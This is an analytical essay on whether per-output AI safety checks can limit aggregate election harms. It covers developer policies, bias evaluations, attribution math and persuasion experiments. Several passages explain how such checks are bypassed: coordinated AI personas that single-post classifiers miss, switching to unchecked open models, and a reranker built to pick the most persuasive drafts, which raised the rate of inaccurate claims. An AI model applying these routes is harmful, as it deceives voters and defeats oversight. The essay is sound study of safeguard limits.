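# Whether checks on individual AI outputs can limit societal harm to elections

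## Output checks and election harms

Companies that run AI chatbots and image generators set rules for their use, many of which concern elections. Software does much of the enforcement, checking one piece of text or one picture at a time. An output check is a test that an AI safety system applies to a single prompt, answer or conversation, before or after the output reaches the user.

The election harms that people most often fear from AI are aggregate harms, meaning that a property of a whole population gets worse. For example, citizens stop believing that officials count votes honestly, supporters of rival parties come to loathe each other, or the losing side refuses to accept a result. Each of these harms arises from many messages, sources and events together. Whether checks on single outputs can limit such harm depends on what a check measures and what the harm consists of.

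### How an output check works

A check starts from a policy category, a written description of something the developer prohibits. False voting information is a typical category. Google's version covers content that misleads voters about how, when and where to vote (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*).

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a text message telling a city's residents that polling day has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday. A classifier, a program trained on labeled examples to sort text into categories, reads the request or the drafted reply and assigns a harm score, a number or label for how likely the text is to fall into the prohibited category or how serious a case it is. When a general language model does this job by following written instructions, developers call it a grader. The system compares the score with a threshold. If scores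 run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8, a draft that scores 0.93 triggers an action and one that scores 0.4 is sent to the user. Lowering the threshold blocks more messages with false polling dates, but also more innocent questions about whether polling day has changed.

A check can lead to actions other than refusal. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes filters that rewrite or reject the instructions going into a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, allows the company to block an output in real time and to warn, throttle or suspend the user. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has added a milder response. Requests for images that depict election interference, or that may discourage voting, now produce cartoon-like illustrations where they might have produced photorealistic ones, according to the October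 2026 update of *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026).

Harm scores are less precise than they look. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two graders on 250 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades came from the probabilities it gave to its next token (a word or part of a word), but Anthropic had only the finished text from OpenAI's GPT-5, so it could not set the same confidence threshold for both. GPT-5 also graded some pairs of answers as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the prompt asked. Metaxa and Engler write that random variation within a model can change which speech it counts as toxic. The scale also has no unit of social harm, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a text does twice as much damage to an election as one that scores 0.4.

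### What developers' rules and tests score

Anthropic prohibits automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin, content that falsely appears to come from a candidate or election authority, and false or misleading information about candidates, voting procedures or election security. It also prohibits disrupting voting or counting and using deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. Every item involves deceit, disruption or threat, so the list does not cover an openly partisan argument that is accurate and honestly labeled.

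OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, 2026, go further by prohibiting political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* narrows the campaigning ban to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may draft a speech with ChatGPT for a person to deliver, but they may not use it to produce campaign emails or texts, or messages tailored to segments of the electorate, even if a human reads each one before sending it.

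A paragraph of the permitted speech can be identical to a paragraph of the prohibited email. They differ in how many copies exist and where those copies go, which can't be seen in the text. To enforce such a rule, a company has to look at accounts and patterns of use, and both OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators who do. Their work goes beyond output checks in the strict sense, but it covers only activity on the company's own service.

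Developers also test their models before release. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 600 prompts, half harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. A model passes an item by declining a harmful request or fulfilling a legitimate one, so a model that declined to write a campaign leaflet would fail that item. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or about one failure in 600.

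The same two models scored lower, at 94% and 90%, in simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to manipulate opinion through fake personas or fabricated material. These tests are informative about whether a model follows a rule. But Anthropic chose the prompts, and the percentages don't measure how often real users make such requests or how many people read the results.

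Tests of even-handedness are meant to detect subtler problems than rule-breaking. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), researchers gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair requesting help from opposing political viewpoints. A grader judged whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and separately recorded refusals and acknowledgments of opposing arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on even-handedness, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. When used as graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of items, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise.

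Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers only one reply to one short prompt and that there is no agreed definition of political bias. The test also counts every topic equally, which matters a good deal for elections because a subject that almost nobody raises weighs as much in the average as the one that dominates the campaign.

OpenAI built a comparable instrument. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, with five political slants on each of 100 topics. GPT-5 graded each response from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking for five faults:

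- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without good reason

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an example in which a user asked why the United States pays for "endless wars" and not for healthcare or education. A reply that openly agreed with the complaint scored 0.67.

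OpenAI also ran its grader over a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers responses on every subject, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. A billion responses could still include up to 100,000 biased ones. How much that matters depends on who read them and what they did next, which a grader can't measure.

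### Three aggregate harms and how researchers measure them

Trust in elections is the belief that officials run an election fairly and count the votes accurately. Researchers measure it with survey questions about both, typically asking how confident people are that officials counted votes correctly in their own area and across the country. The local and national answers should be kept separate because someone can trust the count in their own area and doubt it elsewhere. To measure trust across a population, researchers use the average answer or the share of people above some level of confidence.

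A fall in that number is not always a harm. If officials lose ballots or a governing party rigs the count, people who learn of it should trust the election less. Their distrust is warranted because it rests on good evidence about how the election was run. Distrust is unwarranted when people doubt an election that the evidence shows was sound. Survey answers look the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence, such as an audit of the count, a court finding or an observers' report, to tell which kind they have measured. High trust in a rigged election is also a failure, though it would look like a good result in a trust survey alone.

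A check that penalized any text likely to lower trust would therefore suppress accurate reports of a botched count. Anthropic's prohibition avoids this because it depends on whether information is false or misleading. A model that tried to be even-handed by giving equal weight to "the count was sound" and "the count was stolen" would mislead people wherever the evidence clearly favored one claim. More broadly, Metaxa and Engler doubt that political neutrality benefits the public when misinformation is more common on one side than on the other.

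Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing party's supporters, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Two people can agree on most policies and still despise each other's party. Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rate their feelings towards a group. A person who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55, and researchers average these gaps across a sample. The average needs careful interpretation because different attitudes can produce the same gap. Ratings of 60 and 5 also differ by 55, but they show a much colder attitude towards both parties. A gap can also widen because people have warmed to their own party, with no change in how they see the other.

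Destabilization is harder to measure. It includes candidates or their supporters refusing to accept a result, unrest after a vote, and the annulment of an election. No agreed scale combines these, and it isn't obvious how one could, because a riot and a court ruling differ in kind, and an annulment may be the correct response to real fraud. The events are also rare, so there are few cases from which to establish a normal rate. Broader measures of democratic health have the same trouble. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the organization Freedom House uses 25 separate factors to rate countries on political freedom.

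### A false polling date and a million true messages

Output checks are best suited to catching false polling dates. A classifier with access to the official calendar can detect the error without knowing who will read the message. The harm is also concrete, since some people turn up on the wrong day and don't vote. Lai and colleagues identify false information about polling locations as one of the more measurable harms from generative AI. Voter suppression is illegal in the United States, so states hold records of incidents. Researchers could also ask people who had planned to vote which information they consulted and whether it took them to the right place. The size of the harm is the number of people who didn't vote but would have if the information had been correct. A check that stops the message saves those votes, at least where people would not have seen the same falsehood elsewhere.

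Suppose a million messages accurately report that a printing error spoiled some ballots in a county, but none mentions that officials found the error within hours and replaced every ballot. Someone who reads one message learns a true fact, but after reading forty in a week, from what look like forty unconnected people, they may conclude that the election is failing.

None of the million messages contains a false statement. A strict reader might call one "misleading" under Anthropic's policy, but would have to know what it left out and judge that the omission mattered, and a short true message always leaves something out. OpenAI's bias grader marks down one-sided coverage unless the user asked for a one-sided explanation, as a partisan would. OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging would apply if a single campaign generated all the messages to help its candidate, but if a million people each asked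 for one out of sincere alarm, there would be no scaled campaign and nobody would have broken a rule.

The messages might still lower trust in the election further than the evidence warrants, or they might have almost no effect. We cannot tell which by reading them more closely, because their effect depends on how many people saw them, how often, and what else those people saw.

### Adding up, tracing and seeing

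Whether checking individual AI outputs can limit harm to an election depends on three separate questions, and answering yes to any one of them does not answer the other two.

If each permitted message lowered trust by at most a known, tiny amount, multiplying that amount by the number of messages would give an upper limit on the total loss of trust. This calculation is valid only under certain conditions, mainly that repetition does not make messages more effective and that readers do not pass the effect on to other people. It also requires knowing how much each message could lower trust, which a harm score does not measure.

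Attribution means establishing how much of an aggregate harm a given output, system or actor caused. It requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without that output, system or actor. For an attitude such as trust in democracy, Lai and colleagues argue, researchers would need a baseline for both the attitude and the sources that feed it, and a way to exclude or control for other influences. They would also need to know which content came from AI. OpenAI now puts an invisible watermark on its images, which helps, but Lai and colleagues warn that watermarks are easy to fake or remove. Of the 86 articles and reports they reviewed on generative AI's harms to the information environment, only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies on narrow topics. A survey could therefore establish that trust had fallen without researchers being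 able to tell how much of the fall was due to a chatbot.

A developer's classifier checks only what passes through that developer's own service. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June 2026 that Elon Musk's company xAI had no clear election policies, and that Meta's election statement gave no information about safeguards for its AI models. The same model can also behave differently from one product to the next because, as Metaxa and Engler note, the companies that build on it add their own filters. Voters also get information from candidates, broadcasters, group chats and neighbors, which output checks don't cover. All of these sources together affect a voter's trust, so a developer that caught every prohibited output on its own service would still limit only its own share of what voters see.

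## When a limit on each output limits the total harm

Limits on the effects of individual outputs add up to a limit on their total effect. An output's marginal effect is the change it causes in an outcome, such as a candidate's vote total or average trust in the count, when it is added to everything else people see. If the marginal effect of an output never exceeds d, then N outputs change the outcome by at most N × d.

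We can prove this by considering the outputs one at a time. Each output moves the outcome by at most d from wherever the earlier ones left it, so N outputs can move it by at most N × d, whatever their order. If some outputs push in opposite directions, the total is smaller.

The hard part is "added to everything else people see", because d has to be the largest effect an output could have in any circumstances, whether it is the only political message someone gets all year or the fortieth that week. An experiment measures the effect in one set of circumstances, so researchers have to argue that it would be no larger in the others.

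### A hundred million voters

Suppose a country has 100 million voters, and each has two conversations about the election with a chatbot. Suppose also that no conversation changes a voter's probability of choosing candidate A by more than 0.05 percentage points. The 200 million conversations can then change A's expected total by at most 100,000 votes (200 million × 0.0005), or 0.1 percentage points of the vote. Reaching that maximum would require every conversation to push in the same direction. If all of A's extra votes came from a single rival, the gap between the two would change by 200,000 votes, or 0.2 points.

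A limit like this would be worth having. If A won by two points, nobody could reasonably say the chatbot decided the election. If A won by 0.1 points, the chatbot might have decided it, although 100,000 votes is an upper limit and the true figure could be zero.

### Scores, audiences and sources

To use the calculation, a developer needs a value of d for the outputs that its check lets through. It can get one from a threshold only if harm scores rise and fall with marginal effects, so that every output scoring below 0.8, for example, has an effect below some known size. But harm scores don't measure marginal effects. An accurate message about spoiled ballots might score 0.02 for misinformation and still lower trust more than a crude forgery that scores 0.95 and convinces nobody. Lowering the threshold would block more forgeries but still let the accurate message through.

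Checks also miss some prohibited outputs, and Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even rare failures can accumulate into a substantial risk at large scale. If a check stops 99% of a million prohibited outputs, 10,000 get through, and these may have much larger effects than the permitted ones. The limit on total harm then has two parts, one for the permitted outputs and one for the missed ones. If only one person reads each missed output, the missed outputs can change at most 10,000 votes, since each person has only one.

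That reassurance no longer holds once people copy an output, because N is the number of deliveries, not the number of outputs checked. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a synthetic version of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to "save their vote" for November. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimated audience of 25,000. A check on the voice generator might have covered only one recording. A developer can count the conversations on its own service, but it usually can't track a recording or an image once a user takes it elsewhere.

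Conversations can also be unevenly spread among voters. In the example above, two conversations per voter gave a limit of 0.1 percentage points everywhere. If voters in one close district had twenty conversations each, the limit there would be one percentage point, and the national average would barely change. A developer would therefore need to know who received the outputs as well as how many there were.

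Each developer checks only its own service, so a limit on AI's total effect would require a value of N × d for every service. If even one service lacks that value, the sum has no upper limit. Blocking an output may also achieve less than it seems to, because the user can ask another model for the same text.

Even one product can be hard to check when several companies control its parts. Neumann and Singh (2026) note in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company typically sees only its own part. A test of the underlying model might not show what reaches a voter.

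### When effects reinforce one another

The addition goes most seriously wrong when d is measured in one set of circumstances and people encounter the outputs in another. Repetition is the simplest case. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites psychological research implying that repetition can make falsehoods feel truer over time. Suppose the first message of the week lowers a reader's confidence in the count by 0.01 points on a 100-point scale, the second by 0.02, and so on up to 0.10 for the tenth. An experiment with single messages would give d = 0.01, and so a limit of 0.10 for ten messages, but the actual total would be 0.55.

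Repetition can also make each further message less effective. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) assumes that each extra dollar spent advertising to the same person adds less in sales than the dollar before, and cites supporting evidence. If political messages behave like that, the first message has the largest effect, and multiplying that effect by N overstates the total. It seems plausible that both patterns occur, with repetition making familiar claims less effective and unfamiliar ones more credible, but an experiment on single messages can't distinguish them.

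AI also makes it easy to fake agreement among independent witnesses. Real agreement of this kind is good evidence, so forty reports from forty people should count for more than forty from one person. But one operator could use AI to run a thousand accounts with invented names, histories and writing styles, and have them report in different words that something looked odd at their polling station. One such post gives a reader little reason to change their mind, but a reader who sees thirty may conclude that people all over the county have noticed something odd.

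A classifier that reads one post cannot find the other 999, but an investigator who can compare accounts might, for example by noticing that they share a payment method. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that automated ranking on crowded platforms may favor claims that recur across accounts, so the operator could gain reach as well as credibility. Their paper does not measure how much such a false consensus changes opinion. The personas would also have to compete with what voters learn elsewhere, for instance from a neighbor who worked at the polling station.

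A milder version of this problem can occur without an operator. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about "belief homogenization," in which many people who rely on a few similarly trained models end up framing an issue the same way. Someone who hears the same argument from five friends may take it as five separate judgments even if all five got it from a chatbot.

People also persuade each other. Suppose that every ten voters whom the chatbot persuades persuade another five, who persuade others at the same rate, and so on. The 100,000 votes from the earlier example become 100,000 + 50,000 + 25,000 and so on, for a total of 200,000. If every ten persuade nine, the total is a million. A trial that tracks only the people who talked to the chatbot would miss the additional votes.

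The calculation fails more completely when there is a tipping point. Suppose a losing candidate will contest the result if at least 40% of his supporters believe the count was rigged, and will otherwise concede. A message that raises this share by a thousandth of a point won't affect his decision if the share is 35%, but will lead him to contest the result if the share is less than a thousandth of a point below 40%. The limit still holds for the share itself, but it is useless for the candidate's decision, because one message can cause the entire harm, and multiplying the entire harm by N gives no limit at all. Real candidates don't follow such an exact rule, so a message would more realistically change the probability of a contested result. But that change would be much larger in a tense election than in a calm one, so a value of d from a calm year wouldn't apply in a tense one.

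Election offices can also reach a tipping point, when they receive more requests than they can answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that after the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many public-records requests that jurisdictions such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from election work to finding documents. If an office can answer 200 requests a week and receives 190, ten more cause no delay. If it receives 300 a week, the backlog grows by 100 every week, even if each request is lawful, accurate and polite.

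### How many people it takes to measure a small effect

Even if effects simply add up, someone has to establish that d really is as small as 0.05 points. The most reliable method is a randomized trial, in which researchers assign people by chance either to have the conversation or not, and then compare the share of each group that votes for A. The two shares will differ a little by luck, so the groups have to be large enough for a real difference to stand out. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

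n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who vote for A, and d is the difference to detect, written as a fraction. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of size d. With p close to 0.5 and d = 0.0005, n is about 15.7 million, so the trial needs more than 31 million people across its two groups. Showing that an effect is smaller than 0.05 percentage points takes a similar number.

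Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size would usually find. With 5,000 people in each group, it is 2.8 percentage points, or 56 times the effect in the example. Even if such a trial found no difference between the groups, its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would extend about two points in either direction. Multiplying two points by 200 million conversations gives an upper limit of about 4 million votes. A finding of "no significant effect" in a trial of ordinary size therefore barely limits the total.

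Adjusting for how participants said they intended to vote before the trial would reduce the number of people needed. If those intentions accounted for 80% of the variation in how people eventually voted, the required number would fall by 80%, to about 3.1 million per group. That is still a very large trial, and because ballots are secret, researchers would have to rely on people's own reports of how they voted.

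Advertisers have the same statistical problem, even though their data is better. Lewis and Rao analyzed 25 randomized experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online ads. In a representative retail campaign they describe, the ads cost 14 cents per customer. Customers spent an average of $7 each while it ran, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ, was $75. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. An experiment with 2 million people, half of whom saw the ads, would very probably detect an effect of that size, but one with 200,000 would miss it 74% of the time.

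An effect on votes is even harder to detect. The 35-cent effect is 0.0047 of a standard deviation, whereas a 0.05-percentage-point effect on a yes-or-no outcome near 50% is 0.001 of a standard deviation. At the same power and significance level, the trial of conversations would need about 22 times as many people as the trial of ads.

Only ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably detect any effect on sales from a campaign that broke even. Three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. In the published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks (a person-week is one person observed for a week).

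Comparing chatbot users with non-users avoids the need for a randomized trial but introduces a worse problem, because existing differences between the groups can be much larger than the chatbot's effect. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an ad pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the advertiser shows it to people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, the existing difference is 600 times as large as the ad's effect. People who ask chatbots about politics probably differ from other voters in age, education and interest in the election. An analyst would have to adjust for those differences almost perfectly to detect an effect of 0.05 percentage points.

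The effects of chatbots may still be small. A developer might be right that d is 0.05 points or less but have no practical way to prove it.

### Why a joint harm may not divide into shares

In law, attribution usually starts with the but-for test, under which a contribution counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test gives strange results when causes combine.

Suppose a county's voting machines break down, a chatbot tells its users that such breakdowns indicate fraud, and a riot follows that required both. Under a but-for test, a cause is responsible for any harm that would not have happened without it, so the breakdown and the chatbot's answers are each responsible for 100% of the harm. Now suppose a chatbot and a television channel spread the same false claim to the same people, and either alone would have been enough to start the riot. Removing only one would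 not have prevented the riot, so each is responsible for 0% of the harm, although together they caused all of it.

The chatbot and the television channel also show why d has to be the largest effect in any circumstances. A trial that removed only the chatbot or only the channel would find no effect. Adding those two results would give a limit of zero, even though the two sources caused a riot. For the chatbot, d has to include its effect when the channel is silent, which nobody would observe while the channel was broadcasting.

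Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer about causation with a degree of responsibility. If at least k other things would have to change before a cause became decisive, its degree is 1/(k + 1). When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 win, five votes would have to change before any one of the others became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a degree of 1/501 for each voter in a 1,001–0 win. The degrees add up to 6 for the six winning voters in the close election and to nearly 2 for the eleven in the landslide, so they are not shares of a whole.

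Epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem because most diseases have several causes. Their attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not occur if an exposure, such as smoking, were absent or reduced to a specified level. It is in effect a but-for test for a whole population, and it has the same difficulty with joint causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* quotes estimates that attribute 39.1% of worldwide deaths from esophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco, which add up to 115.8%. The sum can exceed 100% because some cases need several factors at once and, as *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains, count towards every one of them.

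*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* then divides the deaths again, under additional assumptions, so that the shares add up to 100%. It attributes about 42% to the five factors acting separately, 33% to combinations of them and 25% to other causes. An honest account of harm to an election might similarly attribute a large part of it to the combination of a machine failure, a rumor and a candidate who repeated the rumor.

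An attributable fraction also requires a causal comparison. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* warns that a calculation based only on association could assign a share of infant deaths to eating Swiss cheese. The comparison also has to involve a specific change. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that better statistics can't settle what the fraction means until someone specifies which intervention would remove the exposure. Shutting down a chatbot, adding a link to official results and refusing all election questions are different interventions, and each would produce its own fraction. If the chatbot refused, for example, some users would find more accurate information on the web and others would find worse.

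The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, always produces shares that add up to the total. An analyst imagines adding the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much harm each one adds. A cause's share is its average over all the orders. The breakdown and the chatbot each get 50%, because whichever comes second adds the whole riot. The chatbot and the television channel also get 50% each, because whichever comes first adds the whole riot. Epidemiologists' average attributable fraction uses the same procedure but removes causes instead of adding them. It averages quantities that *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* defines as the extra disease prevented by removing one factor after certain others have been removed.

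| Method | Riot needs both causes | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, attributable fraction | 100% each | 0% each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 50% each | 50% each |

The chatbot's answers get a Shapley share of 50% whether the riot needs both causes or either one is enough. Removing the answers prevents the riot only if it needs both, so the share doesn't show whether removing them would work, which is what a regulator would most want to know. The equal split comes from a convention of giving equal weight to every order in which the causes could be added. That may be a reasonable way to divide a fine, but it is not a fact about what happened.

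The method also needs an estimate of the harm for every combination of causes. Five causes have 32 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a medical study with 1,306 people, estimated all 32 combinations of five health measures and found no share distinguishable from zero. For an election, researchers would have to estimate how the same country would have behaved without various sets of broadcasters, candidates and chatbots, but they can observe only one combination.

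### The 2026 papers on accumulating harm

Several papers from 2026 argue that AI safety work gives too little attention to harms that arise in aggregate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat government as a loop in which the public sends in demands and information, institutions process them, and the results go back to the public. They describe seven ways AI could break this loop, some of which can happen without any model misbehaving. Their clearest example is a public consultation in which every participant is a verified citizen who used AI to help write a comment. Officials have long treated a well-argued comment as a sign that the writer cares and made an effort. When every comment is well argued, officials can misread public opinion even though no single comment breaks a rule.

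Their argument about information is similar. Producing a plausible claim now takes little effort, while checking it still takes journalists and officials a long time. A large amount of acceptable material can therefore delay the moment when everyone knows what happened. In an election, a correction that arrives after the vote may be too late.

The paper's examples support only parts of this argument. The Biden calls and a fake video of Ukraine's president calling for surrender were both deceptive impersonations, which a working output check should block. The records requests in Maricopa County were each permissible and together overwhelmed staff, but activists organized them without advanced AI tools. The full claim, that a mass of acceptable AI outputs can damage an election, is an inference from these two kinds of evidence. It seems reasonable to me for offices that must legally answer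 every request, but much weaker for broad attitudes such as trust.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) focus more on what happens to one person over time. They use "accumulative AI risk" to mean risk that develops through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of people's exchanges with AI. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. An election version would be a user who asks every evening whether the day's news proves that officials are cheating. Each answer acknowledges the worry and offers a plausible interpretation. After a month the user may find it hard to consider any other explanation, even though a reviewer would approve each answer on its own.

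Li and colleagues present their example as a scenario to investigate. They cite a four-week randomized study of chatbot use, unrelated to elections, in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. The paper's strongest claim is that finding no unacceptable answer in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use, because the sample contains no information about how people change. This follows logically, whether or not sustained use turns out to be harmful.

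Großmann makes the same argument about whole systems, writing that alignment, or acting in accordance with human values, "does not generally compose". Systems that each behave well can produce bad results together through competition and feedback. Safe parts therefore don't guarantee a safe whole, but the argument doesn't establish how often the whole goes wrong.

### Replies to the argument

Output checks still prevent identifiable wrongs, such as a vote lost to a false polling date or a fake call from the president. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree that refusing to generate deceptive content limits the most blatant attacks, and that training models to flatter users less would reduce how much beliefs harden. But they object to treating such measures as sufficient.

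Another reply is that institutions can keep a false message from changing an election's outcome. A rumor about the count has to get past reporters, party observers, recounts and courts before it changes who takes office. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, whose effects depend on how fast people and organizations adopt it. They argue that societies have time to adjust, and that many of the best defenses against misuse lie outside the model, such as in the platforms that distribute content.

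Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond that institutions may now have years to adapt instead of decades, and that AI may weaken the very institutions that need to adapt. They also report a case that supports the optimists. When fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread in Taiwan, the government convened 447 randomly selected citizens, who recommended making platforms liable for the advertisements. A law followed, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the law caused the whole fall, and impersonation is easier to define than a misleading pattern of true messages. Still, the case suggests that a government can respond quickly once it identifies a specific problem.

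Many effects may also cancel out, because opposing campaigns use the same tools and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will push different people in different directions. If 55% of the 200 million conversations in the earlier example pushed voters towards A by the maximum amount and 45% pushed them towards B by the same amount, the net change would be 10,000 votes, a tenth of the limit.

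Whether this is reassuring depends on the harm. Suppose the chatbot makes A's supporters and B's supporters a little colder towards each other, by the same amount. The vote totals might not change, but the average gap on a feeling thermometer would widen with every conversation, because the two effects add for affective polarization.

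## Experiments on AI messages and conversations

Calculating a limit on total harm requires a value for d, the largest effect one output can have. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that use AI models to try to change people's political views. These experiments mostly measure opinions about policies or candidates, and sometimes actions such as signing a petition. They don't measure trust in elections or hostility between parties, so any conclusion about those harms is an inference from how easily a model changes other opinions.

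### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI model that argued for a particular position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterward, everyone rated the statement again.

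The control group's ratings indicate what the other group's would have been without the conversation, so the effect of the conversation is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. In some studies, researchers contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

An effect of ten percentage points on this scale is not the same as a ten-point change in the vote, because it could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 50, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved. Someone who moves from 10 to 20 has changed their opinion but would probably still vote the same way.

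### What made the models persuasive

The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, and a version from August 2024 moved them by 8.6. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two are the same size and differ only in post-training, the later stage of training when developers shape how a model behaves. Size mattered less, with a model trained using ten times as much computing power being about 1.6 points more persuasive.

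In the UK experiments, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. In a US study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The UK result seems more reliable to me because the experiments were so large, but the advantage of conversation may depend on the model and the issue.

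The UK researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This is much like an output check in reverse, since a check would block the highest-scoring draft. The method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model like that and run it without a developer's output checks. Across all the models, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

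Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. With that combination, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

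### Arguments about real candidates

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy they have rarely considered. Lin and colleagues tested whether conversations with AI could change support for a candidate in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in this experiment, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

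The pro-Harris model had the larger effect, moving likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. The site also reports shifts of about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Vargiu and Nai report effects of ten points or more in Massachusetts, where the models were used to persuade people about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

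Ordinary political advertising has a smaller effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) concluded from 59 randomized experiments that the effects of political ads are "small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, write that the 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

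The consistency of the ad results is as useful for setting d as their size, because an estimate from one campaign is a fair guide to the next. Chatbot effects, however, varied from 1.5 points to about ten depending on the country and the candidate. A developer that had tested its model only on American voters would have badly underestimated the effect in Poland.

### AI against expert human persuaders

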